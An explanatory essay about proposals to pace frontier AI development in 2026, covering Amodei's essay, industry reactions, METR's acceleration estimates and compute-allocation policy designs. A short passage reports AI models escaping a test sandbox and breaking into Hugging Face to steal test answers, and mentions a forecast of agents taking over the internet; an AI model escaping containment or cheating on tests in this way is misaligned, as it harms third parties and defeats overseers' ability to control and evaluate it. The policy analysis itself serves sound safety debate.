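# Pacing AI progress: whether it can be slowed by choice while still looking fast, and how to use the time gained

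## What does it mean to pace AI progress, and why was it proposed?

Pacing artificial intelligence (AI) progress means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve, without necessarily stopping their development. The term came into wide use in the summer of 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement about it. Pacing became a political issue on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, that progress "will still seem fast", and that the time gained must be used well. Within a day, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. Two days after the essay appeared, the President of the United States called the fears behind it a hoax.

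The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given time, including those that companies use internally but have not released. Developers train a model by running vast quantities of data through it and adjusting its internal settings until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer. Both training and inference use compute, the chips and data centres that do the work, which engineers measure as an amount of calculation. A company that trains less therefore has compute to spare. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, names serving existing models to paying customers and safety research as the two main uses for it.

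AI companies now use their models to do the research and engineering that produces better models, which is called AI research automation. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which models help build their successors, which then help build theirs. The loop is "full" when no human takes part. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes a warning from the policy analyst Samuel Hammond that a weak form of the loop already exists, because models do part of the software engineering. Hammond thinks that closing the loop completely would make progress explosive and perhaps uncontrollable.

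### Slowing, pausing, withholding and banning

People arguing about slowing AI often confuse four measures. Pacing means that models keep improving, but more slowly than their developers could manage. A pause temporarily stops improvement at the frontier. The AI safety commentator Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine onto the back of the car.

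Pacing and a pause can delay progress by the same amount. If models would otherwise improve at a steady rate, a year at half speed leaves the frontier six months behind where it would have been, and so does a six-month halt followed by a return to full speed. (The halt causes less delay if chips accumulate during it and developers then use them to catch up.) During a pause, safety researchers study the models that existed when it began, whereas under pacing they also get stronger models, which bring both new evidence and new dangers.

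Delaying a model's release postpones public access without delaying the model's creation. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, said his company had held back its AI agent Muse over safety and security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). A developer can still use a withheld model for AI research, so the frontier may advance at full speed without customers seeing it.

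A ban forbids anyone from building a certain kind of system, however slowly. Senator Bernie Sanders has pressed for a forced pause together with a law making the most advanced AI illegal. Under such a law, developers could still build less advanced systems as fast as they liked. Pacing alone doesn't forbid any system, so a paced developer eventually builds whatever an unpaced one would have.

### How the idea developed

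For years, people who worried about catastrophe from AI gave little attention to slowing it down. Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, challenged this in December 2022 in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). Grace used "slowing down AI" to include reducing the speed of AI progress in general, moving people and money from riskier work to safer work, and halting some categories of work until their safety is well established. Grace thought the first guess about whether to do any of this should be "probably", without claiming to know, and that colleagues were dismissing the idea without much thought.

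Much of Grace's case rests on precedent. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing half a million people a year worldwide. Biologists organised a moratorium on early experiments with recombinant DNA, and hardly anyone pursues human cloning, even without an explicit agreement between countries. These cases are good evidence that societies hold back valuable technologies quite often, but weaker evidence about a race in which a handful of companies have each staked tens of billions of dollars on getting ahead.

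Grace also collected the objections people were raising at the time. One was that slowing careful developers lets reckless ones get ahead, and another was that worldwide coordination is hopeless. A subtler objection was that safety work may be most productive just before dangerous systems arrive, so the best plan is to get close to them at full speed and slow down only then. All three were raised again in 2026, the last as part of the argument for pacing.

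In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best model) for at least six months. Elon Musk was among those who signed it (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). No laboratory observed the pause.

The next large appeal, a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" and dated 28 July 2026, came from employees of frontier AI companies. By Willison's count, 1,324 of them had signed it by early August, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. (Alignment is the work of making a model's behaviour match what people intend.) The statement asked the US government to back an international effort to build the technical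 and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as WDEZ reported.

The signatories asked for a way to slow AI progress without asking anyone to use it yet. They wrote that competition presses every company and country not to slow down alone, and that society may need "the option to buy time", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. The modest wording helps explain how employees of rival companies could sign the same text. It also means we can infer little from a signature about how much slowing the signatory would accept, or when.

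Pressure for firmer measures grew over the following weeks. In August Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reminded them that each company had at some point promised to stop development if its safeguards fell behind, and demanded that they stop. A letter of 4 September, available on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), asked the laboratories to immediately negotiate among themselves a pacing framework that outside parties could verify. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

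### Amodei's argument

Amodei's essay begins with the benefits of AI, which Amodei expects to include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. It then gives two reasons why Amodei became convinced that companies should nevertheless slow down. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it has become better at building the next generation of AI. Left unchecked, that process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems it produces.

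The second reason is an incident of July 2026. During an internal test, OpenAI models escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI code, to steal the answers to the test. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei argued that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe, and that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. That forecast is his personal judgement about the trend, while the incident is better established. The incident also matters for choosing between measures, because one of the models involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to the company's statement in Nolan, so a rule about release dates would not have covered it.

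Both reasons assume that safety progress takes time, and that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of systems will not be disastrous. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes this point and adds that it holds even if AI models do most of the alignment research, since the models also need time to do it.

According to the essay, Amodei did not support slowing down in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and studying them for signs of danger was like doing human psychology on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. Amodei believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent them on alignment.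 His argument is the timing objection from Grace's list, with the added claim that now is the time to slow down.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access close to that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
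- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The lead American companies hold over Chinese ones limits what the second step can achieve by itself. Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

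Amodei defined pacing as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. He said explicitly that it does not mean halting training. Under this definition, a developer is held back only when its safety work has fallen behind. The "limits on the rate" in the second step sound more like a speed limit, which would bind even a developer whose safety work was in order. The two approaches would slow AI by different amounts and need different rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a sequel published in November, sets out principles for legislation and proposes, among other measures, a waiting period between finishing a model and using it for AI research.

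### First reactions

Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business SpaceXAI, reposted the essay within about an hour and wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in a post that the frontier needs to be paced and promised independent evaluators the same employee-like access. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces the post. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed working through.

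Altman's later comments best show what the endorsements amount to. Altman said that AI progress will remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and monitoring have significant costs. On this account, progress slows because safety work is done properly, so Altman was endorsing the gate. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Hassabis had earlier proposed an industry-funded standards body to test frontier models, and that Musk had suggested competitors spend a week or two examining each other's new models. All three involve checks, which slow development only if a company that fails one has to wait. As Huamani and Berkowitz report them, the endorsements include no rate, starting date or rule about who waits for whom. Berkowitz remarked the next morning that the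 companies had yet to show they agreed on what "slow" meant.

Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each company already has enough reason to train its models safely at its own pace, because people will not want agents that ignore their instructions and companies face heavy liability for harm. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument, saying that a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, and that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". This argument is convincing for faults that customers notice and can punish. It is less convincing for the Hugging Face break-in, which happened inside a developer's own test and harmed a third party, so the incentive to prevent it would have to come from liability rather than customer choice.

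President Donald Trump objected because of China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters on 13 September (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). The next day he described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He wrote that if they waited for the government instead, the proposal would look like an attempt to capture the regulators.

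Some people who did not oppose regulation also suspected the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, says the call may be sincere but notes that a slowdown would be strategically useful to the frontier companies. If these critics are right, the public has reason to want outside verification. Their criticism does not settle whether a slower frontier would be safer.

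Others thought the proposal was too weak. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving had already argued over the summer that nobody at a frontier laboratory should be working on capabilities, and that if one laboratory stopped, it would be easier for the rest to stop. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". They disagree because Amodei hopes for a great deal from a year or two, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years.

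### The separate claims inside the proposal

"We must slow down, and it will still seem fast" is consistent if the slowdown is relative to how fast AI would otherwise progress. The policy writer Dean Ball, who signed the July statement, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". Suppose, with invented numbers, that models gained 10 points on some scale last year and that automated research would raise the gain to 40 points next year. If companies held it to 20, progress would be half as fast as it would otherwise have been, but still twice as fast as last year. Whether the real frontier resembles this example depends on how fast AI is advancing and how much of that speed comes from AI itself.

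The same example shows why pacing would be hard to confirm. An observer could measure the 20 points but not the 40, which is the progress that would have occurred without pacing. A company that had held back on purpose would produce the same record as one that had run into technical trouble, or one that had promised restraint and then fallen behind its own forecasts. Evidence of pacing therefore has to come partly from what companies do with their compute and their unreleased models.

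The proposal also assumes that somebody can slow frontier AI development and bear the consequences of doing so. Rules about compute, research automation and waiting periods would each slow progress by a different amount, and a measure that works well across an industry may ruin a company that adopts it alone. At the national level, how much room there is to slow down depends on the lead over China, and the participants disagree about that lead.

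The value of the time gained depends on whether researchers and institutions can remove the obstacles to safety in the months available, and on whether anyone directs people and compute at them. A company could slow its models' progress, keep its lead and satisfy its evaluators, yet use the year it gained to sell more inference rather than to work on safety.

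## How fast is AI advancing, and how much of the speed comes from AI itself?

The best public estimate, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers only one company. It estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, and that AI assistance probably explains most of the increase. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. A deliberate slowdown at Anthropic would start from roughly that speed. But AI capability has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" only means something relative to a chosen measure. Most of the argument relies on two measures, the capability index and the time horizon.

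### The capability index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers score their models. A single benchmark is a poor gauge of how fast AI is advancing, because good models soon approach a perfect score, and after that the scores barely distinguish better models from worse ones. On SWE-bench, which tests how well models fix bugs in real software, scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

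A capability index avoids this problem by linking many benchmarks together. The Epoch Capabilities Index, built by the research group Epoch AI, combines 37 of them, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch assumes that each AI model has one capability number, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The expected score is then

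score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and stronger models score closer to 100%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the recorded scores. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. If an old model and a newer one were both tested on some easy benchmarks, and the newer one and the latest were both tested on some hard ones, the overlaps place all three on one scale.

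Plotting C against each model's date gives a line whose slope is the number of points gained per year. This slope can measure the speed of progress because, under the formula, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever the model starts. However, the scale depends on an assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks. A different assumption would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others, which could turn a straight line into a curve.

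Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which uses different benchmarks. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more coding and more "agentic" tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, while the upper end of Epoch's index depends more on mathematics. If he is right, a company that improves quickly at coding would appear to progress faster on the AECI than on Epoch's index.

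Analysts also have to decide what shape of trend to fit. Epoch AI has compared a constant rate, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), and several curves that steepen continuously. A sudden change of slope and a gradual acceleration can look much the same over two years but lead to very different forecasts.

### The time horizon

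METR's time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to the model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a three-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person three hours, however long the model itself needs.

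The model behind the first ChatGPT had a horizon of about 30 seconds, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached three hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Anthropic reports a similar rise for its own models, from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. In the last of those years the horizon grew eightfold, or three doublings in twelve months, which matches METR's published doubling time of about four months. The earlier trend had a doubling time of about seven months, which would have given a 3.3-fold increase per year.

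The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally changes the horizons but not the doubling time. If METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, however, the doubling time would be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

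The longest task in the original set took a person 30 hours, according to Todd, so the test could not precisely measure the time horizon of a much stronger model. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic's staff were using in early 2026, METR could say only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours. The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. Todd puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours for 50% success and one hour for 80%.

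METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker on work that needs judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees found none of them useful. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but a computer can't check whether a research direction is a good choice, and success may take months to show.

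Even tasks with automatic checks can make a model look more capable than it is. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from index scores with the lengths of real tasks that agents complete inside companies. (An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor.) At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Benchmark tasks and everyday research tasks differ too much for this to refute the trend, but a company clearly cannot expect an agent to complete every job shorter than the published horizon.

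### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They neither asked for nor received access to try unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

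The records included the dates on which unreleased models became available to most employees, so METR could place those models on the same graph as public ones. Including recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published to about 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

METR's main statistical finding is that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the new rate, Anthropic makes nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads the new slope on the graph as about 29 points a year, which would make the old one about 15.

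The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, especially the assumed spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier numbers were understated, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

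METR therefore based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup as of October 2026, but considered this guess substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

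The 80% applies to the increase in speed. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1, and Anthropic without AI assistance would be moving at about 1.2. On these figures AI provides some 40% of the company's present speed. The rest comes from people, from growing compute and from whatever else changed in late 2025. (The subtraction is rough, because these causes probably multiply one another's effects.)

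Readers cannot check most of this and have to rely on METR's word. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern for anyone who wants AI to advance more slowly.

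*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, so the assessment does not cover that division.

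METR's finding matters for Anthropic's rules, which define "dramatic acceleration" as AI progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in it. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra says she thinks Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold as well. Cotra works at METR but took no part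 in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

### What the companies report about their own research

*When AI builds itself*, published by the Anthropic Institute in mid-2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

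The report also describes tests of Claude models on AI research. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make that code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

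Anthropic also tested AI models' judgement at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another Claude model, which had been shown how each session ended, compared the researcher's next step with one proposed by an AI model. It rated the AI's step better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. These scores are useful for comparing the models, but they aren't a fair comparison with researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

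The automation of research at OpenAI is uneven. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

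Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but only 25% of the complex coding tasks for inference. A research project needs both kinds of work, and people still have to do or repair whatever the agents fail at. OpenAI itself wrote in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of staff activity.

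### Why faster staff do not mean equally faster progress

A researcher who spends half the day writing code and the other half planning experiments and interpreting results could finish at most twice as many experiments if writing code took no time and each experiment still needed the same planning and interpretation. In practice, researchers can change this split, for instance by running many quick experiments instead of thinking hard about a few.

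Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a standard economic formula to estimate how much a researcher's total output speeds up when they produce eight times as much code. The formula raises the increase in code, here 8, to the power of the share of time formerly spent on coding. If that share was one half, the speedup is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This estimate hardly changes if coding and other work substitute for each other more or less easily than the formula assumes.

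Code quality matters more. In a trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for each task. Correcting for wordiness near the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5, though some colleagues disagree.

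Staff surveys are not much more reliable. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research employees, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The early-2025 trial is a reason to doubt such estimates, because its participants believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Tools have improved greatly since then, but METR has struggled to repeat the experiment. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI, which probably makes the measured benefit too low. In May, METR (2026) judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

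Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that a fourfold productivity gain could mean several things. Every employee might do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The company might instead work as if it had four times as many employees, which would help much less because people working in parallel have to coordinate and wait for one another. Or it might mean only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, although some of those tasks were worth doing only because AI made them quick.

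Even if all staff really worked four times as fast, Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, would not expect progress to quadruple. Its calculation has two steps. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so Redwood estimates the speed of research as

research speed = (staff speedup)^0.55 × (increase in compute for experiments)^0.45

With no extra compute, a fourfold staff speedup makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Research accounts for only about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so overall progress is ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times the original rate. The table applies the same calculation to other estimates of the staff speedup.

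| Staff speedup | Where the figure comes from | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Redwood Research's best guess for Mythos Preview | 1.2 |
| 2.8 | Kwa's formula, from eight times as much code | 1.5 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff poll of March 2026 | 1.75 |
| 5.3 | The speedup needed to double progress | 2.0 |
| 12 | Informal Anthropic staff polls of October 2026 | 2.9 |

The exponents are guesses. Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for staff, and over that range a fourfold speedup makes overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast as before. The calculation also leaves out that ideas get harder to find. Cotra includes this, reasoning that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so staff need ever more help to sustain the higher rate. Cotra roughly estimates that doubling the rate of overall progress now takes a tenfold staff speedup.

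That is close to the twelvefold speedup in the October polls, though employees answered those with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. If METR is right that AI caused about 80% of a doubling, Redwood's formula still implies a roughly fourfold staff speedup, while Redwood's best guess in the spring was 1.55. Either AI became far more useful to Anthropic's researchers within about six months, or AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or the formulas give compute too much weight.

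### What is uncertain about the baseline

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer offers a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that to AI research automation, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit from large-scale reasoning training, only later. This explanation fits the public data and agrees with METR's view that factors other than AI mattered at the start. METR's evidence that AI is now the main cause is mostly redacted, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. The answer matters for pacing because restricting AI research automation can remove only the speed that automation provides.

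Part of the rise may also have been a single jump. When dprkay replotted METR's graph, a large jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data quite well. METR's newer internal models are evidence against a jump alone, because they kept improving faster than the old trend after it, but a jump combined with a milder acceleration remains possible.

It is even harder to judge whether the speedup will grow. IFP, a policy research institute, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but says that the resulting acceleration is less well understood. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details. Without pacing, Anthropic's models will gain 29 points next year if the slope stays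 the same, and 58 if it doubles again. Limiting the gain to 29 points would not slow progress in the first case but would halve it in the second.

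## Which choices slow AI development, and by how much?

A company improves its models with compute, people and, increasingly, AI models that do research. Larsen and Dean point out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that a rule that slows the company down has to take away some of these or make the company use them less efficiently. A pause, compute floors and a cap on research all take away compute. A waiting period keeps a company's newest model out of its own research. A risk limit lets the company choose the method, as long as outside assessors judge the danger low enough.

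Most of the public debate about pacing deserves the complaint in Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knows what pacing means or how to do it. By November 2026, however, researchers had worked out several designs in some detail. Most of the designs come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and wants it to go much more slowly. Nearly all the estimates of how much delay each design would cause come from the group's forecasting model.

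### A pause with every chip serving customers

The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal would require AI companies to use all their compute for inference for outside customers. This would leave no chips for training, but companies could keep earning money from their existing models. The project thinks the US government could order such a pause almost immediately, and sees it as a stopgap until officials can enforce a rule that allows training to resume.

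An inspector has to confirm that every chip is either serving an outside customer or idle. Any training breaks the rule, so nobody has to decide which research counts. A company could still generate training data early and save it for later, and its engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. Those improvements, and any chips that arrived in the meantime, would help the company once training resumed.

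*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a looser pause that one company could declare by itself. The company could stop only its frontier training runs, or also its small-scale research into capabilities, and could draw the line to suit its own teams. This choice makes a large difference, because if small experiments continue, the company starts its next training run later but with better algorithms, which recovers much of the lost time. Lifland reports that delaying a pretraining run (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) by six weeks while research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

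### Compute floors

The AI Futures Project's next proposal lets training continue on a small scale. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. An unpaced company in Larsen and Dean's illustration uses about two-thirds of its compute for that work, so the minimums would cut that share by more than 90%.

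To enforce the customer floor, an inspector has to check that the customers are real and that the company doesn't train on anything their use produces. Otherwise, a company could sell inference to a friendly firm, have that firm use it to generate training data, and buy the data back. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to enforce these rules if the penalties were harsh, but would prefer auditors who can see what employees see.

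The safety floor is harder to enforce, because much research improves both safety and capabilities, and the company understands its own work far better than a regulator does. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish the research they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would then have little reason to cheat, because it would pay for all of the work and its competitors would get the results. The inspector would only have to check that the research was published.

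Safety researchers learn most by working on a company's real models and code, but a company forced to publish everything would keep those out of the experiments. The project suggests starting with a floor of about 5%, low enough to do no harm even if all of it went to capabilities. Companies could withhold code that reveals a model's design, and auditors would decide on further exceptions. If the arrangement produced useful safety work, the government would raise the floor to 25%. Even then, the project assumes some leakage to capabilities, which it models as equivalent to another 5% of the company's compute.

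Requiring an AI company to use a minimum amount of compute for safety doesn't necessarily slow AI development. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities, safety and customers. New capabilities arrive later only if the extra safety compute comes from capabilities research, and arrive on the same dates as before if it comes from customers. If a government sets a minimum for safety but not for customers, the company can choose between the two. It would probably rather serve fewer customers than fall behind in research, unless it badly needs the revenue.

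Governments could also tie the minimum share of compute for safety to how capable models are. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that companies promise to devote a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. ptd admits that this proposal is far weaker than the AI Futures Project's plan, but argues that companies might accept it.

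### A cap on research compute

A cap limits the share of compute that goes to capabilities research and lets the company decide how to use the rest. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a 20% cap reduces capabilities work from 66% of compute to 20%, while the share serving customers grows from 19% to 51%. Most of the remainder goes to safety research and classifiers that detect misuse.

The inspector needs a complete account of the company's chips. Under Larsen and Dean's scheme, the company logs every job's owner, chip type and hours used, plus the code and data for research jobs. It converts chips into a common unit, and people and AI classifiers sort the jobs. Anything that helps capabilities counts towards the cap, even if it also helps safety. In the longer web edition of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30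 randomly chosen projects that the company has classed as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would verify the figures.

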